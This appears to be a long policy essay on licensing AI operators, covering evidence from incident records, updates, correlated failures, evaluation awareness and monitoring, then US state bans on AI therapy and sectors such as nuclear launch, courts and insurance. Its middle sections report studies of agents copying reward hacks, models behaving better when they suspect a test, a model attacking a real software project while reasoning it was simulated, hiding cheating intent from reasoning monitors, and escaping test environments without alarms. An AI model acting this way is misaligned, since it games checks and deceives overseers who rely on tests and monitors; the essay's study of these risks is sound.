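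Regulators could use more common warning signs in the same way when licensing AI. Utah could count every renewal in which the AI overlooked a dangerous drug interaction, whether or not the patient was harmed. But the FAA knew how an engine failure led to danger, and nobody has a figure that firm for how many overlooked interactions lead to an injury. A regulator could estimate one from medical research and revise it as injuries occurred. It should treat the result as less certain than an engine count.

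### When the system or its surroundings change

A record is evidence about the version of the system that produced it, and AI developers update their systems often. Even a small update can alter behaviour in cases that nobody thought to test. The strictest response is to restart the record after every update. But a company that updates monthly and handles 2,000 cases between updates could then never show that its failure rate is below about 0.15%. It would also have a reason to delay useful fixes.

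Ignoring updates would be worse. Zhao and colleagues took an intermediate approach with Waymo's test cars, whose software changed during testing. They took 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over and applied models that estimate how reliability grows as engineers correct faults. Such a trend helps in judging a developer's general progress, but it can't guarantee that the next update will continue it.

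The FDA tries to address future changes to AI devices in advance by letting manufacturers file "predetermined change control plans". Each plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The plans work well for predictable changes, such as retraining an X-ray model on images from a new scanner, but much less well for replacing the underlying language model, because the manufacturer can't describe the new model's faults before it exists.

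A licence could give a changed system some initial trust but require further testing before it replaces the old version. The new version would first process old cases whose outcomes are known, and reviewers would examine those in which the two versions disagreed. If they disagreed on 300 of 30,000 cases, the review would take days instead of months. The new version could then handle a small share of live cases before replacing the old one. Replaying old cases is a weaker test when the system talks to people, because the records don't show how a patient would have answered a different question. Comparing the two versions also misses any mistake that both make.

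A good record may be worth less in a new setting, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much less, using the example of a driverless vehicle that has completed 200 scenarios in the new setting without a failure. With no earlier record, a conservative calculation gives 84.4% confidence that the vehicle fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to only 89.9%, and further old scenarios add less and less. This limit partly reflects doubt about whether the new setting is harder than the old one. New scenarios helped more than old ones, which supports California's demand for fresh miles when a company moves onto a new type of road.

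### When copies fail together

Ten thousand decisions by one AI system may provide far less evidence than ten thousand decisions by different doctors. If the system is wrong about one drug, it will be wrong about it every time. If its first thousand patients all take the same statin, their uneventful renewals provide little more evidence than one renewal would.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for cases that come in groups. If each group has *m* cases with a correlation of *ρ* between them, a sample of *n* cases is worth about *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. Suppose 1,000 renewals come from 100 clinics, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.2 within each clinic. They are worth about 357 independent cases, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.3% to roughly 0.8%. The regulator rarely knows the correlation in advance, so it would do better to require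 cases from many clinics and many kinds of patient than to rely on the correction. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that a Bayesian assessor needn't assume independence.

Shared faults also cause harm all at once. A failure rate of one in 10,000 might mean occasional isolated mistakes, or years of good work followed by a day on which every copy fails. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had a backlog of requests because so many cars needed help at the same time. Testing each car separately would probably not have revealed this problem.

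AI agents can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests was faulty and failed correct code. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test. In one model, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% did, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

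Catching cheats didn't stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the rejected attempts. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

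These results come from programming tasks with a deliberately faulty test, and models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem given to the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. We therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how often a group of licensed systems would go wrong in a hospital. Still, they show that the same model can behave very differently alone and in a team. If a company has earned its licence with one agent working alone, the regulator should treat a move to many agents that share their work as a new step, with its own tests.

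### When the system can tell that it is under test

The formulas also assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. An AI system might work more carefully under test, as a person on probation may. Researchers call a system's recognition that it is, or may be, under test "evaluation awareness". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same regardless of that recognition. A licensing authority needs evaluation invariance, and can accept evaluation awareness in a system that has it.

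The most capable models now very often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it might be under evaluation.

Suppose a system passes 1,000 test cases without a failure, but in 960 of them it considers that it may be under test. If that thought always made it behave better, only the other 40 cases would be evidence about ordinary use, and 40 cases without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 7%. This is the pessimistic extreme, because considering the possibility of a test is different from believing it, and neither proves that the system acted differently.

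Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports on research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. Special training had reduced covert misbehaviour in two OpenAI models, now superseded, from about 13% to 0.4%. The researchers found that recognising a test caused the models to misbehave less, so part of the improvement may have been limited to tests.

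The size of the effect is less clear for newer models. According to cheema, Anthropic found that test awareness had shaped a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about whether this awareness made the choices safer or more dangerous, or by how much. A regulator would need that information to correct a test result.

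A model can act more recklessly when it believes its situation is simulated. In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model recognises the test, so bad test results should narrow a licence more readily than good ones widen it.

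A system's written reasoning may reveal an intention to cheat, but training can teach the system to hide it. Baker and colleagues (2025), whose work Vaid summarises, found that a monitor reading a model's reasoning could detect cheating on programming tasks. When they made the monitor part of the training reward, models trained intensively in this way kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid the intention.

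A licensing authority could produce the same result by narrowing a licence whenever a log contained a worrying sentence. Developers would then have a reason to train their models not to write such sentences, and the logs would look better even if the models behaved no better. The authority should penalise harmful actions and let companies disclose worrying reasoning without automatically having their licences narrowed.

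Monitoring is also becoming less reliable in general, so an empty incident log is weaker evidence than it was a year or two ago. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some have weakened faster than AISI expected. In one simulation, 凤凰网科技 reports, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave a weakly protected test environment succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model's safeguards were switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

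### Checks that don't rely on good behaviour

Incidents from real use are harder to dismiss than test results because they involve actual patients, roads and consequences, but people have to notice and report them. If pharmacists and patients report only one harm in ten, 30,000 prescription renewals without a report support only the claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The regulator could estimate the reporting rate by fully reviewing a random sample of cases and checking what share of the harms it finds had already been reported.

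A large search of records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company examined about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic held all of these records, which came from testing and training. A regulator searching the records of several hospitals would have a harder job. It should also use a reviewer unrelated to the system under review, since two copies of a model may overlook the same mistake.

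Unannounced audits deal more directly with evaluation awareness. If the regulator picks real cases at random after the system has finished them, nothing in a case can reveal whether anyone will check it. A system that behaves well only when it expects a check would then have to behave well all the time. These audits work best on decisions that reviewers can judge afterwards from independent records, such as laboratory results and pharmacy data. They find irreversible mistakes too late to help the person affected, so the most dangerous cases still need a check beforehand.

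Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, because some awareness of being tested never appears in the model's written reasoning. With that access, evaluators could change the internal signs of this awareness and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A regulator could make such access a condition of the higher steps. The results would help it decide how much to discount a clean test record, though they would depend on how well researchers understood what they were changing.

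The most dependable safeguards work however the system behaves. After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring during tests and tighter control of internet access. AISI (2026) later stated that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The separate chlorine controller at the invented water utility is one such safeguard. In a pharmacy, ordinary software can reject any renewal of a drug that isn't on the approved list.

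Such limits also reduce the evidence a step needs. If a wrong decision could kill someone, a regulator might insist on a failure rate below one in 10,000 and wait for 30,000 clean cases. If a fixed limit means the worst likely result is a mild illness, the regulator might accept one in 1,000, which takes only 3,000 clean cases. The lower requirement is justified only for the harms that the limit blocks. A chlorine controller won't stop an AI from leaving a failing pump running, and a list of approved drugs won't stop one from renewing an approved drug for a patient whose kidneys can no longer cope with it.

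## What happened when US states closed psychotherapy to AI?

Illinois's ban on AI therapists took effect in August 2025. Several states have since passed similar laws, though Tennessee's law stops companies only from presenting a chatbot as a mental health professional. At least one therapy app has blocked users in Illinois. But there is no public record of a fine under any of these laws, and people can still have much the same conversation with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

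### What the Illinois law bars

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as a service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals include psychologists, social workers, counsellors and music therapists.

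These professionals may still use AI for administrative and supplementary support, as long as they take full responsibility for it. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and drafting messages about appointments. Supplementary support includes keeping therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress and finding services to refer them to. Before using AI for supplementary support with a client whose sessions are recorded or transcribed, the therapist must explain the AI's purpose in writing and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests that therapists will need a separate consent document.

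A therapist may not let AI do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- produce treatment plans or recommendations without the therapist's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states.

The rule on treatment plans allows AI use with human sign-off, but the ban on detecting emotions has no such exception. Taken literally, the ban would stop a therapist from using software that searches session transcripts for signs of suicidal thinking, even if the therapist checked every alert, although the law is meant to protect clients.

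The act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people with experience of mental illness or addiction, and public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the limits on therapists' use of AI don't apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the act would also forbid psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which lawmakers almost certainly did not intend.

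The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. For an app that held 1,000 therapy sessions, the maximum would be $10,000 if the whole service counted as one violation and $10 million if each session did. The department may investigate any suspected violation, but developers don't have to register with it or report anything to it. It will therefore depend heavily on complaints, and users who like an AI therapist have little reason to complain.

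### Which states bar the service?

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide published by an app company, counts six states with such laws. It includes Utah, which regulates the chatbots without banning them, and omits Colorado and Maine, possibly because it covers only laws that Moen could read in an official text.

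The six laws in Moen's guide differ a good deal in what they forbid.

| State | In force since | What the law bars |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Therapy by AI, and advertising it |
| Nevada | July 2025 | AI programmed specifically to give mental health care, and any claim that an AI system can provide it |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Therapy by AI |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Mental health services by AI, and advertising them |
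| Tennessee | July 2026 | Advertising or presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Utah | May 2025 | Selling users' health information, and aiming advertisements at them based on what they type |

Tennessee's law therefore isn't a sectoral prohibition. A company there could sell an app that conducts a full course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a common talking treatment for depression and anxiety, as long as it didn't present the app as a qualified professional. The law is less than a page long, but LexBlog (2026) notes that it lets private parties sue, and Moen gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation.

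Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from describing an AI system as a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist, or implying that users can get professional care by talking to it. Companies also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, so a company that built an app to treat people cannot comply just by changing the app's description. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000.

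Nevada is also stricter with clinicians. They may use AI for administrative work, including organising session notes, but not to provide care directly to patients. Unlike Illinois's law, Nevada's has no provision allowing therapists to approve AI-drafted treatment plans. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers, though their staff may use it under a policy from the state's education department. That policy must include a way to examine the AI's accuracy and effectiveness, which at least creates an official reason to collect evidence.

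Rhode Island copied the structure of Illinois's law almost word for word, according to Moen. The purpose clause of the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) is more specific about the danger, referring to psychological harm "including death by suicide". It aims to ensure that mental health services are delivered by professionals and not "independently" by AI systems. Vermont's ban applies to a "corporation or entity", as quoted in PPC Land's *vermont bans ai only therapy and tightens data broker rules*, whereas Illinois's also covers individuals.

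Utah's law instead lets companies offer mental-health chatbots without first getting a licence, but requires them to tell users that they are talking to AI before the first use, after seven days away and whenever users ask. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defence.

### California's veto

California almost became the largest state with a ban. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that Senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 903 in January 2026 and that it passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Both votes were far above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the legislature hasn't overridden one in more than forty years.

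The bill took its title and much of its structure from Illinois's act. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill's stated purpose recognised that AI could expand clinical capacity if people used it safely. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, reports that the bill would have barred anyone from advertising psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, meaning one designed to keep up a relationship with its user. It would also have required a licensed professional to approve AI's work in triage (sorting patients by urgency) and screening (checking them for a likely condition).

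Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed the bill because he found its restrictions too broad and objected to requiring direct approval of routine screening results. His objection to the screening rule is reasonable, because a depression questionnaire has a fixed scoring rule and a therapist who approves hundreds of scores a week adds little. But it doesn't justify letting AI conduct therapy, and Newsom invited legislators to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgment.

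California still has some protection. Newsom signed another bill, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' judgement. A 2025 law, AB 489, already prohibits companies from having an AI system imply that it is a licensed health care provider. Each profession's licensing board handles violations, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences. In April 2026, though, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in *Mental health professionals* (2026) that concerns remained about chatbots claiming to be licensed doctors and psychologists, despite recent legislation.

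### Fines, withdrawals and Pennsylvania's lawsuit

No state has announced a fine or published counts of complaints and investigations under these laws. Rhode Island's, Vermont's and Tennessee's laws were less than six months old at the start of December 2026, so the lack of announcements there means little. Illinois's and Nevada's laws were more than a year old. Companies may be obeying the laws, or the states may not be looking very hard for violations.

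Some companies did react. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash, an AI therapy app, got a message saying that the law had shut out apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to do harm. The website of another app, Earkick, had called its chatbot an empathetic AI counsellor and now called it a "chatbot for self care". Illinois lawmakers presumably wanted companies to change more than their wording, but the law exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, which gives companies a reason to try rewording their descriptions.

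Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025, before either the Illinois or the Nevada ban took effect. Its founder mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting federal authorisation. Attributing every closure to the state bans would therefore exaggerate their effect.

Pennsylvania used its existing licensing law instead of waiting for a ban. In May 2026 it sued Character.AI, whose users create chatbot characters and talk to them, for the unlicensed practice of medicine. The state says a character presenting itself as a psychiatrist told an investigator that it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. The company says that its characters are fictional and that it warns users not to rely on them for professional advice.

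A disclaimer does little to offset a false licence number, particularly if the user is distressed or very young. The state can also use existing law without defining AI therapy, and that law applies to a service that nobody sells as treatment. But legislators wrote the licensing laws for people, so a court has to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software plays a doctor, and who is responsible for a character that a user wrote. The state would also have a harder case against a chatbot that gave similar counselling without claiming any qualification.

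### The same conversation with a general chatbot

Suppose a man in Chicago can't sleep after his divorce and asks a general chatbot for help. It sympathises, asks what he thinks about at night and suggests CBT exercises. If an app sold as an AI therapist gave the same replies, the company would be breaking Illinois law, but it is much less clear whether the general chatbot's company is breaking it.

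Illinois's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, but only in a "clinical or professional setting", and the man is in his bedroom. The main ban applies in any setting, but it covers only services provided to improve mental health, and the chatbot's developer can argue that it provides a general-purpose tool. A regulator might answer that a developer is providing therapy if it knows that many people use its chatbot for therapy and designs it with them in mind. The act doesn't specify how much knowledge or design would be enough.

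Nevada's test is clearer but easier for a general chatbot to avoid, because its developer didn't program it specifically for mental health care. Developers do train general chatbots to respond carefully to suicidal users, and they might do less of this if a regulator could read the test broadly enough to count that training as programming for care.

Chatbots with invented personalities fall somewhere in between. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a character called "Psychologist", which presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening and reassures anxious users. The name alone could break a rule against posing as a therapist, but Nevada's rule applies only if the company made the claim itself or "knowingly" caused the system to make it. A rule on claims would probably not apply if the character were called "Good Listener", even if the conversation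 were identical.

People were already using general chatbots for mental health advice before the bans. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025, and about 13% said they had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent each week.

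These figures show that much of the activity happens outside therapy apps, but they don't show whether the bans moved any of it there. No published study has compared Illinois residents' use of general chatbots before and after August 2025 with use in states such as Wisconsin or Indiana. Some of Ash's users probably switched to general chatbots, since these are usually free and already on their phones. If so, they moved from a product designed for mental health to one that may have fewer safeguards for it.

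Another group of laws applies more directly to these conversations. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes rules in twelve states on telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors and responding to crises. The laws also address bots that misrepresent themselves as licensed professionals. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. These laws allow the conversations but require a response when one turns dangerous, such as referring a suicidal user to a crisis service.

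Whether they cover a chatbot like the Chicago man's depends on the definition. California's definition, as set out by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with some exceptions. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are seeking safety rules worded to exempt some of their key products. They have many bills to try to influence, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026.

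### Did the states ban something that works?

The harms behind these laws are serious. McQue reports that a Colorado girl who began using AI chatbots at 13 died by suicide within a year. This doesn't by itself show that a chatbot caused her death, but in tests, chatbots have given replies that no competent therapist would give. In 2025 Moore and colleagues, a group including Stanford researchers, tested how chatbots responded to a user who had just lost a job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. A chatbot offered for therapy expressed sympathy and then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers.

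Well-designed systems can do better. In the best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, published in March 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The gap remained at eight weeks. Anxiety and concerns about weight and body shape also improved more with Therabot.

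The 3.5-point difference in depression scores is worth having, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison group was on a waiting list. Those people knew they were getting nothing, so some of Therabot's advantage may have come from attention or the expectation of getting better. The researchers also monitored the conversations, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct unsuitable replies such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot whose messages were checked by people soon after it sent them, which is much closer to the first step of a trust-scaled licence than to an app that anyone can download.

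In a Ukrainian trial, also published in 2025, Spytska assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in war zones to eight weeks of either a chatbot called Friend or three sessions a week with a therapist. Anxiety fell by about 30% with the chatbot and 45% with the therapists on one standard scale, and by 35% and 50% on another. The therapists did clearly better, although few patients anywhere get three sessions a week. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come with time.

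The evidence on Ash is weaker still. A 2025 study by its developer and outside researchers followed 305 users for ten weeks and found that their depression and anxiety decreased, but it had no comparison group. People often start using such an app when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved anyway.

A chatbot's value therefore depends on what the person would otherwise get. Someone who can see a good therapist would probably do worse with the chatbot. But the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release promoting SB 903, acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Many of them would otherwise face a long wait, so for them the relevant comparison is with a waiting list. *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the Reason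 Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation, argues that Nevada's law could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective treatment. The evidence supports little more than that possibility, because none of these trials was large enough to measure rare, severe harms. If a chatbot caused one suicide attempt per 1,000 users, there would be roughly a 90% chance of it causing none in a trial where about 100 people used it.

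The case for keeping unsupervised AI therapy off the market is stronger than the case for banning supervised trials. Illinois's act has no exemption for research. Its main ban covers services offered "to the public", which might leave room for a closed trial, but a licensed therapist running one still couldn't let AI communicate therapeutically with clients. If lawmakers banned AI therapy for lack of evidence that it is safe, the act also makes that evidence harder to gather in Illinois. Lawmakers could allow approved trials in which clinicians read every conversation and can step in, with a limit on the number of patients and a published count of serious harms.

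The Vermont General Assembly ordered the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to report by 15 January 2027 on regulating mental health professionals' use of AI, with recommendations for legislation. The council's remit doesn't specifically include AI that treats people without a professional, so it may leave Vermont's ban on such AI as it is.

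## Which other sectors might be closed to AI operators, and on what grounds?

Few laws outside psychotherapy close a whole kind of work to AI operators. Lawmakers more often require a human to approve one type of decision, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for an operation, or they issue a policy statement that no court can enforce. The case for a full ban is strongest for nuclear launch and for court decisions that take away someone's liberty. It is weaker for electricity, water and health insurance, where narrower rules could prevent most of the harm and keep more of the benefit.

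### Five grounds for a ban

Irreversible harm is the most obvious ground for closing a sector to AI operators, but it covers too much. Under the EU AI Act, in AGORA's text, the Commission may not treat any harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible when it considers adding a use to the high-risk list. By that definition, irreversibility would close most of medicine and transport. It also gives no reason to prefer people to machines, since a human surgeon's fatal mistake is just as final. Irreversibility is the strongest ground when the authority also has no way to learn how often the system fails. A state can let an AI renew a few hundred prescriptions and count the mistakes, but it can't run that test on nuclear alerts, which are very rare and where even one mistake would be unacceptable.

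Another ground for closing a sector is that one fault could disable many sites at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines, banks and hospitals lost systems on the same day. If one AI system ran every water plant in a country, a single fault could disrupt the whole country's water supply. But a regulator can reduce this risk by limiting how many plants share a model and requiring them to install updates on different days. The risk therefore mostly supports a limit on volume rather than a ban, unless every plant would end up relying on the same one or two models anyway.

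Some decisions may be legitimate only if a human makes them. A person sent to prison can reasonably expect the decision to come from someone who understands what prison is, has to give reasons and can lose their job for abusing the power. Greater accuracy doesn't meet that expectation, so this ground could justify a permanent ban. It is hard to decide which decisions it covers. Hardly anyone minds a computer working out a tax bill, but most people would probably object if one decided to take a child away from its parents.

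If AI does the work for long enough, people may lose the skill to take over. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the decline can start before a machine takes over, because firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect to become worthless. A ban on AI operators would keep people in practice, but so would reserving some shifts or cases for them.

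The last ground is the gradual passing of power from people to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people put deliberate pressure on them, by voting or boycotting, and partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers to cooperate. If AI does the work, that need disappears, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

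The argument is partly a contested forecast. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power. This ground for prohibition is also hard to apply to a single decision, because one AI clerk disempowers nobody and it is unclear how many would. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps". Limits give up something valuable, so companies have a reason to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't.

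I find the argument most persuasive where the state uses force against its own people. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, so a government that needs them has to consider whether they will obey.

### Nuclear launch

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. A machine programmed to retaliate on that warning would have fired. One good judgement doesn't prove that people are reliable under such pressure, but no authority could build up a record showing that a machine was more reliable.

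American law only weakly restricts the use of AI in nuclear launch. The defence authorisation act for 2025 declares it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but this statement of policy carries no penalty. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear launch, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Later leaders can drop these political commitments. Congress did not pass the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2023 bill that would have cut off federal money for any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

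The main argument against a ban is that faster missiles leave presidents too few minutes to respond. Two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, made this argument in 2019 and said the United States might need an automated system to guarantee retaliation. But missile submarines are designed to survive a first strike, so a president or successor doesn't have to answer within minutes. A ban on launch by AI would also leave it free to analyse warning data, which is useful. But if a president has six minutes and sees only the AI's conclusion, the AI has made much of the decision.

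### Court judgments

Since 1978, French data-protection law has forbidden courts to base any judgment about a person's behaviour on automated processing of data meant to assess their personality. The rule is narrower than a ban on AI judges, because it might not stop software from deciding whether a company had paid an invoice.

The EU AI Act doesn't ban AI from the courts. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary of the law, lists tools for preparing court rulings as high-risk. The duties for these high-risk tools start in December 2027. The Act's preamble states that a human must make the final decision, but a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own. EU data-protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects.

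No American federal statute specifically bars AI from deciding cases, but the Constitution gives federal judicial power to courts whose judges hold office "during good behaviour", a condition that is hard to apply to software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence, which in effect excluded AI as an operator.

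Delay is the best reason to allow more than that. Someone who would otherwise wait two years to recover a small debt may prefer an AI decision tomorrow. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute hearings, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. Both parties must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft award.

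Consent matters because people can already choose to have a private arbitrator settle their dispute, but a criminal defendant can't choose to avoid the court. A sensible prohibition would therefore cover sentencing, detention and child custody. It could leave small claims open to AI if the losing side had a right to a fresh hearing before a judge.

### Refusing health insurance claims

Several US states now bar insurers from letting AI refuse care on its own. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or another qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and forbids AI to deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Texas prohibits using automated systems to make such a refusal, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal personally.

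These laws are binding, but they apply to only part of the market. State insurance law generally can't regulate health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves, and these plans cover well over half of the Americans who get insurance through a job. Separate federal rules require a suitable health professional to review refusals of coverage on medical grounds in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public scheme for older people.

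Patients can have a refusal reversed on appeal, but few appeal. KFF, a health research group, found that Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed more than 80% of those. The figures cover all refusals, whether made by people or AI, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, the figures suggest that many wrong refusals stand. The criteria for the EU's high-risk list include whether people can realistically opt out of the decision and whether they are in a weak position compared with whoever uses the system. Both fit the patient's position, since someone halfway through chemotherapy, for example, can't easily change insurer.

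The American laws mostly restrict AI from refusing claims but not from approving them, which I think is their best feature. California's lets AI approve a claim without a doctor but requires one for a refusal. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests and its AI approves 85,000 at once. If a doctor spends ten minutes on each of the other 15,000, the work takes 2,500 hours, or a little more than a year for one full-time doctor. That is a small expense for an insurer of that size, provided that the doctor does spend the ten minutes. Insurers object that the rule pushes them to approve useless or fraudulent treatment, which raises premiums for everyone. They can avoid this by having AI flag those claims for a person to refuse.

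### Power and water

In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian power companies, opened their circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored power within hours, largely by going to substations and closing the breakers by hand. If the companies' staff had lost that skill, the outage would have lasted much longer.

American rules are based on the assumption that a person is in charge, but they don't require that person to make the decisions. Mandatory reliability standards require certified people in the control rooms of the main electricity grid, and states require certified operators for public water systems. Neither rule specifically addresses a control room where one certified person watches an AI system do everything. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) does address AI control of critical infrastructure, but it requires only a risk management policy,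 which the company may write after deploying the system.

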